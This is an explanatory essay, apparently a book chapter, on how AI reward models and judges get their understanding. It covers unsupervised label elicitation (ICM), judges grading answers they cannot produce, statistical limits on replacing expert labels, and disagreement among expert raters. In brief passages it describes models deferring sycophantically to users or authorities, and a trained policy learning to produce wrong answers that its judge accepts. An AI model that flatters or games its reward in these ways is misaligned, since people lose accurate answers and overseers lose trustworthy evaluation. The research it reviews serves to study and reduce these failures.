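The remaining view is that the judge's understanding matters little because the reward model already has its own. The reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict textbooks, bug reports, marked exams and many arguments about what makes a good answer. A network that predicts such text well has probably learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and helpful answers from useless ones. The labels then only need to indicate which of these distinctions people want the reward model to score by.

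Picking out a distinction that a network already draws takes far less information than teaching it a new one. If a network could draw a million distinctions, correct answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single one out, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) left a model of images and text unchanged and trained only a small layer on top of it, with a few thousand parameters and no human preference labels. The layer's scores matched or beat GPT-4o's on three benchmarks for reward models, so the network must already have represented much of what these benchmarks test. But the training pairs determined which reward the layer learned, so somebody still had to choose them well.

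Even from correct labels, a model can learn either of two things. If an engineer labels code without mistakes, for example, the model may learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable model will learn to predict the engineer.

### Labels that fit together

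One way to keep the engineer's influence out of the training data is to use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces an algorithm for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and searches for True and False labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The researchers then train the model on the labelled claims.

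Part of the fit is mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the algorithm shows the pretrained model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ. Adding up the logarithms gives

P(D) = sum over all claims of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled claims)

where D is the whole labelled set. P(D) is never above zero, and it comes closest to zero when the model can guess every label from the rest. This happens when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises.

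"Everything is True" is also such a rule, so the algorithm counts contradictions as well. Two solutions to one problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts against consistency.

The table scores four ways of labelling four claims, using invented probabilities and α = 1. The claims are: (1) 17 + 25 = 32, (2) 17 + 25 = 42, (3) 6 × 14 = 84, and (4) 6 × 14 = 74. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

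| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, True, False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | −4.61 | 0 | −4.61 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

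The correct labels, in the top row, score best. The labels in the next row are right about the addition and wrong about the multiplication, so no simple rule connects them and the model predicts each one poorly from the others. The third row swaps True and False throughout, which is a regular rule but conflicts with what the two words mean in the model's training text. Labelling everything True makes the labels most predictable, and they score below the correct ones only because of the contradictions.

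It would win if α were 50, the value the researchers start with, by about −14 to −21. They also found in practice that maximising U left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly. A search is necessary because n claims have 2^n possible labellings, and the experiments used more than 2,000 claims. It works as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
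2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. The search may also return to an earlier claim.
3. Give it the label that the pretrained model finds most probable after reading the current labelled set.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims, and adopt the best one if it raises U.
5. Keep the new set if U has gone up. If U has gone down by an amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues. Then go back to step 2.

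Suppose the random start wrongly labelled claim 1 True. When the search reaches claim 2, the model labels it True as well, which contradicts the first label. The repair step compares the consistent combinations and finds that "claim 1 False, claim 2 True" fits best with the other labels, so it keeps the correct new label and changes the wrong old one. When the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

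Step 5 lets the search escape a mediocre labelling that no single change would improve. With the researchers' settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first iteration, and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer about a common misconception is true, and in Alpaca, which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that used labels from different sources. GPT-4o's labels are majority votes over ten answers.

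| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human or gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |

ICM nearly matched gold labels on three tasks and beat the crowd workers' labels on Alpaca. The correct answer in the Alpaca test is whichever one most of four people chose, while the crowd workers' training labels record one person's choice per pair. ICM therefore predicted the majority's choice better than training on individual votes did. That is useful, but it doesn't show what happens on questions that most people get wrong.

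The gender task is better evidence, since it has a factual answer that people are bad at guessing. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, and the model did worse when its examples carried the annotators' labels instead of ICM's. The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not make labels accurate.

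ICM's mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. The researchers randomly flipped gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and models using these labels did worse than models using ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are closer to the model's own understanding of what is correct.

The two versions of the paper report different results for assistants trained this way. In the first, a reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. An assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart, as judged by another Anthropic reward model. In the second version, which uses the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised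 assistant only matched its counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

An appendix to the second version reports a result that fits poorly with this view. When the researchers trained reward models on 5,000 preference pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse than them with Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels got 66% right. Human labels mattered more for the stronger model, whereas they should have mattered less if pretraining made judges redundant. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels with future models that are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks.

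Other researchers have also succeeded without labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models to score each step of a solution without step labels or correct final answers, and finds them competitive with models trained on experts' step-by-step labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies ICM to moral judgements and finds that it outperforms both pretrained models and chatbots on the Norm Bank and ETHICS benchmarks.

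*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses description length to explain why labels that fit together might be true. If a model finds a set of answers probable as a whole, it can encode them briefly, much as "all the correct sums" is shorter than a list. Favouring brief descriptions guards against fitting noise. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available measure of brevity because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. This explains why coherent labels tend to follow a real pattern, but that pattern may be "what most people believe" rather than the truth, since this is also a short description and pretraining text contains plenty of examples of it.

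### Simpler methods and larger datasets

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between a weak baseline and the result with gold labels that a method closes. If a model scores 50% with no examples and 80% with gold labels, a method that reaches 74% has recovered 80% of the gap.

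Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The examples apparently help by clarifying the task and the expected answer format. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using gold labels. On GSM8K, random labels leveled off at about 61%, while gold labels reached 68%.

A slightly better method has the model label some claims, removes contradictions, shows the model these labels as examples, and repeats. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap and took minutes, whereas ICM took hours. When the model was also trained on the labels, the method recovered 91% to 99%. Mutual predictability, the most elaborate part of ICM, may therefore add little beyond repetition and consistency. In a LessWrong discussion of the ICM paper, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who mentored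 the follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

These results mostly support the view that the pretrained model holds the understanding. If random labels can bring out most of an ability, the model already had it. But the results also mean that matching gold labels on these benchmarks is an undemanding test, so ICM's success there is weak evidence that it would work on harder problems.

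When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, however, accuracy with gold labels rose by roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods improved less, in most cases not at all, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to large training runs teaching the model something new. The claim that labels only point to existing knowledge may therefore be roughly right for the first couple of thousand labels but wrong for the next 28,000.

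They also found problems with the original experiments. In TruthfulQA, the consistency rule required answers to receive the same predicted label if they had the same gold label, and different predicted labels if they didn't. Suppose four answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city without a national government, and all four are false. Under the rule, all four must receive the same label, so recognising that Rome is a capital settles the other three. The rule therefore leaked information from the gold labels into a method that was supposed to work without them, which makes the TruthfulQA result less impressive than the others.

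Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the rest. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. Someone with gold labels could have stopped it at the peak, but the method is for cases where nobody has them. On the gender task, their model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. Much of the ability that ICM seemed to bring out may have been available with a better prompt.

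### When truth does not stand out

Wen and colleagues built one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a user who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word. The user always preferred that one, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A language model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task indicated that this was what mattered. A modest number of the user's own preferences could have shown that it was.

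Failure is harder to notice when the model finds some other pattern that looks reasonable. One participant in the LessWrong discussion ran a similar procedure on a set of everyday moral dilemmas and asked the model to describe its labels. It had separated options involving restraint and self-care from those involving assertiveness and duty. That division is sensible, but it does not show which option is right.

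*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem systematically. It tested prompting methods, including the repeated labelling described above, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from an easy labelled task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to hard tasks. The study did not include ICM itself or any method that retrains the whole model.

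In one experiment, the researchers took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence reporting what a professor thought the answer was. The professor backed one of the two at random, so the opinion carried no information. Most methods still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers think the professor's opinion reduced accuracy more because agreement with a person is more prominent to the model than style.

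Asking an explicit question did not always help. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this. Without gold labels, a developer could mistake these confident, orderly judgements about politics for judgements about truth.

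Imbalanced training data can also cause trouble. Someone who wants to detect malicious code will probably have a lot of harmless code and very little malicious code. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on the easy labelled task exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a small one. Imbalance is not always harmful, though. On maths problems, two kinds of probe did as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions, and significantly worse when trained only on right ones.

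The last test was whether the methods could recognise questions without a definite answer. It mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the maths near true or near false and the opinions near the middle, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the maths. For every method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation, when it would account for 50% if both kinds of claim received the same spread of scores. Some methods were good at the maths, with a ranking score above 0.8, but were about as confident on the political opinions.

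Combining methods helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests are artificial, since few real datasets mix arithmetic with gun rights. Their finding about the professor matters most here because the main reason to do without human judges is that people approve of things that are wrong, and a model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people approve of. The researcher who mentored the follow-up work urged caution for the same reason, saying that the important case is one where what the model has learned people want to hear differs from what it represents as true.

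Training without labels can sometimes reduce a model's tendency to defer to users. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) has a model answer each question several times and scores the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme originally designed for surveys whose answers nobody can check. On one dataset, a measure of how far the model deferred to a user's statement fell from 23% to 4%, and the model's accuracy when such a statement was present rose from 80% to 93%. But the reward moves the model towards whatever its own knowledge best supports, so, as the paper acknowledges, a model with a false belief would keep it.

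### The kinds of competence that pretraining supplies

Pretraining can supply much of what a judge might lack when comparing the slow program B with the faster program A. A language model that has learned from enough code can write A, which gives it task competence, and can connect B's nested loops with long running times, which lets it spot the fault. The gender task shows that a model can even have an ability that human judges lack. How much pretraining supplies depends on the model, and a model that cannot recognise a fault will miss it however consistent the labels are.

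Pretraining cannot give a model the means to check its judgments. Whether B finishes in time on a particular computer with a particular list is a fact that the training text doesn't contain. A model can estimate it, but making its estimates consistent with one another adds no new measurement. In tests by Findeis and colleagues, models acting as judges improved greatly once they could have the code run.

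Pretraining provides only part of the knowledge of what a user wants. It evidently provides a general idea of helpfulness, since ICM could not have beaten crowd workers on Alpaca without one. But it cannot reveal details about individuals, such as how long a particular user's lists are or that someone likes poems about the sun. The reward model's own biases also influence its scores where the labels don't specify what the user wants.

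These leanings depend on which pretrained model the developers chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The researchers then tested ten leading reward models with 54 phrasings of such questions. Those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models, before any preference training.

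To see whether preference data removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Closing the gap between the Llama and Gemma models took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. In another developer's models, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, although the training method was designed to preserve parts of the original network.

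Neither love nor freedom is the wrong answer, so a better-informed pretrained model would not settle the choice between them. People have to say what they want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues agree in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the ICM work, that developers still need human input such as a task description or a written set of principles. They add that people must also check whether the model interprets those principles as intended.

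## Can a judge who could not do the task still grade it?

If recognising a good answer is enough, a judge should be able to grade answers to questions that it cannot answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *No Free Labels* (2025). They gave six language models 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about maths and reasoning. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and they counted a response as incorrect if it contained any mistake.

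One question describes a company that leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to work out how the lease affects the accounts for the first nine months. The accounting rule spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A judge who doesn't know the rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company has paid so far.

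Five of the six models also acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judge and the humans agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement gives a κ of 0 and perfect agreement a κ of 1. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so a κ of 0.78 means the judge got about 89% of pairs right, and a κ of 0.30 means about 65%.

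The table gives κ for each judge, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. In the last two columns, the judge had a reference answer, written either by itself or by a human expert.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly, no reference | Judge answered wrongly, no reference | Judge answered wrongly, own reference | Judge answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
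| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge graded less accurately on the questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Writing out its own answer first did not help a judge on these questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 65% of pairs to 58%, presumably because it compared both responses with its own wrong answer.

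Some questions may be hard for everyone to answer and to grade, so the gap between the first two columns does not prove that failing to solve a question causes bad grading. The last column is better evidence, because adding a correct answer, with the same questions and responses, restored most or all of the lost accuracy. These judges therefore mainly lacked the answer, rather than the ability to compare a response with it.

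A good answer key could make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B had answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o 68%. When the judges graded one response at a time, Qwen with human references reached a κ of 0.63, against 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. When they compared pairs of responses, the two were about equal, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86 (F1 is another measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1).

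Reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human ones, but a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. Such errors are easy to miss. The maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark whose reference answers were written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because of a dropped minus sign.

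Two features of the experiment make references look more helpful than they may be elsewhere. The people who labelled the responses had the same human references and were told to treat them as correct, so a judge given those references was more likely to agree with the labellers. The researchers also chose questions with one unambiguous answer. Without a reference, checking such a calculation mostly means redoing it, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where checking is much easier than doing.

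Krumdick and colleagues also tried the five reward models that then led the RewardBench ranking. Without references, these models reached a κ of 0.24 to 0.44, which corresponds to picking the correct response in about 62% to 72% of pairs. High scores on a general preference test did not make them reliable on finance.

The evidence from law is similar but less detailed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

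### What an average hides

Suppose a judge can solve 80% of the questions in a test. It agrees with experts on 95% of those and on 55% of the rest. Its overall agreement is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%

A developer who sees only the 87% average may conclude that the judge is reliable, although it does barely better than chance on a fifth of the questions. Another judge could have the same average by agreeing with the experts on 87% of the easy questions and 87% of the hard ones.

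If the questions get harder, so that the first judge can solve only 30% of a new set, and its two rates of agreement stay the same, its overall agreement falls to 67%, while the second judge's stays at 87%. To tell the two apart in advance, the developer has to find out which questions the judge can solve and report its agreement on the ones it can't separately, which requires gold labels for those questions.

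GPT-4o also graded better on questions it had answered correctly. On pairs without a reference, its F1 score was 0.88 for those questions, 0.62 for the others, and 0.82 overall.

### How far gold labels can correct a judge

An inaccurate judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model Y gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. The judge is also wrong on the 20 questions X gets wrong, and with only two possible answers, they must give the same one. X agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 70 they both get right and the 20 they both get wrong. Y, the better model, agrees on only 80 and gets the lower mark. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, on questions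 with two possible answers, this reversal always occurs when every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right.

Developers can try to correct for such errors with a few gold labels. The judge grades a large number of answers, experts grade a small sample as well, and the difference between the two on that sample shows how far the judge is off:

estimated accuracy = average judge's mark on the large set + average of (gold label − judge's mark) on the small set

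Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how far cheap labels can replace expert ones. If the judge agrees with the expert labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge provides. A few hundred expert labels and a million cheap ones therefore cannot replace many thousands of expert labels in this case, which is where developers most need them to.

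If a model answers 1,000 questions and is right 90% of the time, it gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a judge accepts 810 of the right answers and rejects 60 of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct 87% of the time. But 90 of the 150 answers it rejects are right. The judge makes more mistakes (130) than the model (100), so its rejections are poor evidence of where the model went wrong.

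The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the gold labels. At best, the judge makes each gold label worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

gold labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.18, so each label is worth about 1.2, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 gold labels still needs about 820. The theorem follows because ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. The best case is then a factor of two.

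In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two for nearly every combination of judge and model, and was often well below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The exception was Llama-2-7B, which was much weaker than its judges.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply when judging is substantially easier than the task. They also analyze judges that are better than the model. With the standard correction method, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most a factor of four.

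Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would help more. If the developer in the example already knew that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they could work out from its overall acceptance rate of 85%, without new gold labels, that the model is right 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method that builds such rates into the estimate. However, a judge's error rates can vary between models, so rates measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one.

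The theorem is about evaluation, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score. It sets no limit on training, because a reward model can rank outputs correctly even if nobody knows the policy's average accuracy.

### Informing and training human judges

The theorem applies to any judge, including a crowd worker who is right less often than the model. But the experiments so far used model judges, and people may fail in different ways.

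A confident tone misleads people. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers, and crowd workers checking them for errors were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. The models are long out of date, but the finding is about the people reading the answers. Krumdick and colleagues warned their annotators that a model that lacks the answer will generally give a confident wrong one.

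Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether instruction can change how people judge. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move costs one point, a coin earns one point, and reaching the goal earns 50. Two people who both want the highest total may compare clips differently. Suppose the vehicle in one clip makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of −1, and in another it makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first clip scores more points, but the second shows better decisions. Most reward-learning methods assume that people choose by the points scored in the clip. If people choose by how good the decisions are, these methods learn the wrong reward.

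The researchers tried three ways of getting people to judge by a chosen standard:

- showing them the relevant quantity for each clip, such as the points scored or how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones
- training them beforehand to apply the standard
- changing only the wording of the question

Showing people the quantity led them to follow either standard closely, and so did training them. But when people trained on one task had to apply the standard in a new one, they did not follow one of the two standards at all, possibly because the procedure had tired them. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some standards in some settings.

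These results are encouraging for developers who want more consistent labels, but they are weaker evidence about competence. The researchers could show people the relevant quantity only because they already knew the true reward, and someone who knows the true reward doesn't need a judge. The task was also easy to understand, since anyone can follow a vehicle around a grid. The participants needed to learn which standard to apply, whereas a judge who misses a vulnerability in a program may already know the standard.

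### When experts disagree

Replacing judges who lack understanding with experts does not always produce usable labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and discussing practice cases, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

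The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists' ratings scored 0.269 overall and between 0.087 and 0.295 on the individual factors.

The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of what an AI system can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another spread their ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that this rater gave a 4.

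Interviews explained the gap. The strict rater gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had understood the responses, and knowing more psychiatry would not have made them agree. In Coyne's terms, they were answering a question about what the system's designers or the public should want, and expertise does not give anyone the final say on that.

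Averaging the ratings gives a steadier number. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For boundaries, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.22, and it would take 16 raters to reach 0.60, which conventionally counts as good. But even a more reliable average may not represent any rater's view. If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, and a policy trained towards that average follows neither psychiatrist's standard.

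The figures probably overstate the problem for reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. This version of the intraclass correlation counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but if one psychiatrist always gives a point less than another, both still prefer the same response in every pair. Comparisons would not remove all the disagreement. A rater who gives 92% of responses the same mark has no preference on that factor in most pairs, even where a colleague does. With only three raters, the study shows that careful experts can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

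Raters disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points, and least about responses on ADHD, where the difference was 0.46 points. The gap is modest, but the labels were least consistent on the topics where mistakes could do the most harm.

### Answer keys, rubrics and tools

Developers can also leave judges as they are and supply the knowledge separately. The experiments with reference answers show this can work very well when a question has one answer and the reference is correct.

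An answer key can also be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined answers to trivia questions from a public dataset whose labels depend on lists of accepted answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, often because the list was incomplete and sometimes because it was out of date. Only about 4% of the answers labelled correct were wrong.

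Model judges that saw only the lists repeated these mistakes. On 26 correct answers that the dataset had labelled incorrect, they gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also received facts from a search. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts any answer on the list and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. It writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence what it looks up.

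On new questions, this grader's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other methods. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more correct answers. The grader was also more likely to accept wrong answers than the strictest model judge, with an error of 0.073 on those answers compared with 0.027. In training, the gain may not be worth that higher error, because a policy can learn to produce whatever wrong answers the judge accepts.

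Looking things up also works for people. Two annotators produced the gold labels for this test by checking the facts themselves, given only the question and the answer. Their agreement was κ = 0.74, even though the researchers had deliberately included every answer on which their grader and the other model judges disagreed. Trivia suits this method because the answers are easy to find once you know what to search for.

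Developers have used the same idea to build reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, human annotators could consult search engines and language models while checking preference labels. Model judges, guided by the verified labels, then selected millions more pairs. When a judge relies on a language model for facts, the label's accuracy is limited by what that model knows and by the judge's ability to notice its mistakes.

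A single reference is too rigid for longer answers, so experts can write a rubric instead. PRBench, a 2025 benchmark for law and finance, has 1,100 tasks and more than 19,000 criteria from 182 professionals, or about 18 per task. A model judge checks an answer against one criterion at a time. It may be unable to write a good legal memo, but it can probably tell whether a memo mentions a particular deadline that an expert has already decided is important.

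The psychiatrists also had a rubric, which described every point on every scale in detail, but they disagreed anyway. A rubric is most useful when its criteria leave little to interpret, as with "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?" The strict and lenient psychiatrists would probably have given the same answer to that question. They would still have disagreed about how many points it should be worth, but the developers could have settled that once instead of averaging over their disagreement 360 times.

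A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of, so a program can meet every criterion and still have a security flaw. Reference answers have the same weakness when an answer is right in a way nobody foresaw.

### The experiment that is missing

The experiment that Krumdick and colleagues ran on model judges still needs to be run on people. Researchers would recruit judges with a wide range of skill and have them compare answers to hard questions that have gold labels. The judges would then try to solve the same questions before learning the right answers, which would show how well each person grades questions they cannot solve. The grading would come first because solving the questions could itself improve it.

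The researchers would randomly assign judges to work unaided, with a rubric, with search and other tools, or with a reference answer. Judges given a reference would have to solve comparable questions instead, since they would already have seen the answers. The gold labels should come from people who had not relied on the references, so that the references are tested fairly.

The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same pretrained model, and use each reward model to train a policy. If people who cannot solve the questions still pick the right answers without help, being able to recognize a right answer is enough to judge that kind of task. If they succeed only with a reference or a rubric, someone has to understand the task, but not necessarily the judge. If the policies turn out equally good even though one group's labels were much worse,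 the pretrained model must have supplied what those judges lacked.

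## Does a reward model repeat its judges' mistakes or average them out?

It can do either, depending on whether the mistakes are random or shared. Suppose competent judges would prefer program A to program B 90% of the time, but tiredness and misplaced clicks flip 30% of the labels at random. A label then favours A if the judge preferred A and the label survived, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped. The share of labels favouring A is

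0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, to log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, but A still gets the higher score. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels changes a preference rate of p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which stays on the same side of one half as p if ε is below one half.

The noise still means that developers need about 16 times as many labels to be equally sure that most judges prefer A. It also shrinks large score gaps more than small ones. With 30% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference looks like a 70% preference, so the gap on a single pair cannot exceed 0.85 points. A program that 99% of judges reject because it deletes the user's files would trail by 0.83 points instead of 4.60, barely more than B trails A. Developers who know the flip rate can build it into the rule that connects scores to choices, as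 Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time.

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly agree with this calculation. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public set of human preferences. With 30% swapped, one reward model still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the scores still tended to follow the length of the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from clean labels persisted with a slightly looser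 fit, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more labels.

Shared mistakes do not average out. If 90% of judges choose the tidy but slow program because they believe that tidier programs run faster, the best-fitting score gap is 2.20 points in the wrong direction, however many labels developers collect. Agreement between judges does not reveal the problem, and a developer who dropped the judges who often disagreed with the majority would drop the ones who had noticed that the program was slow.

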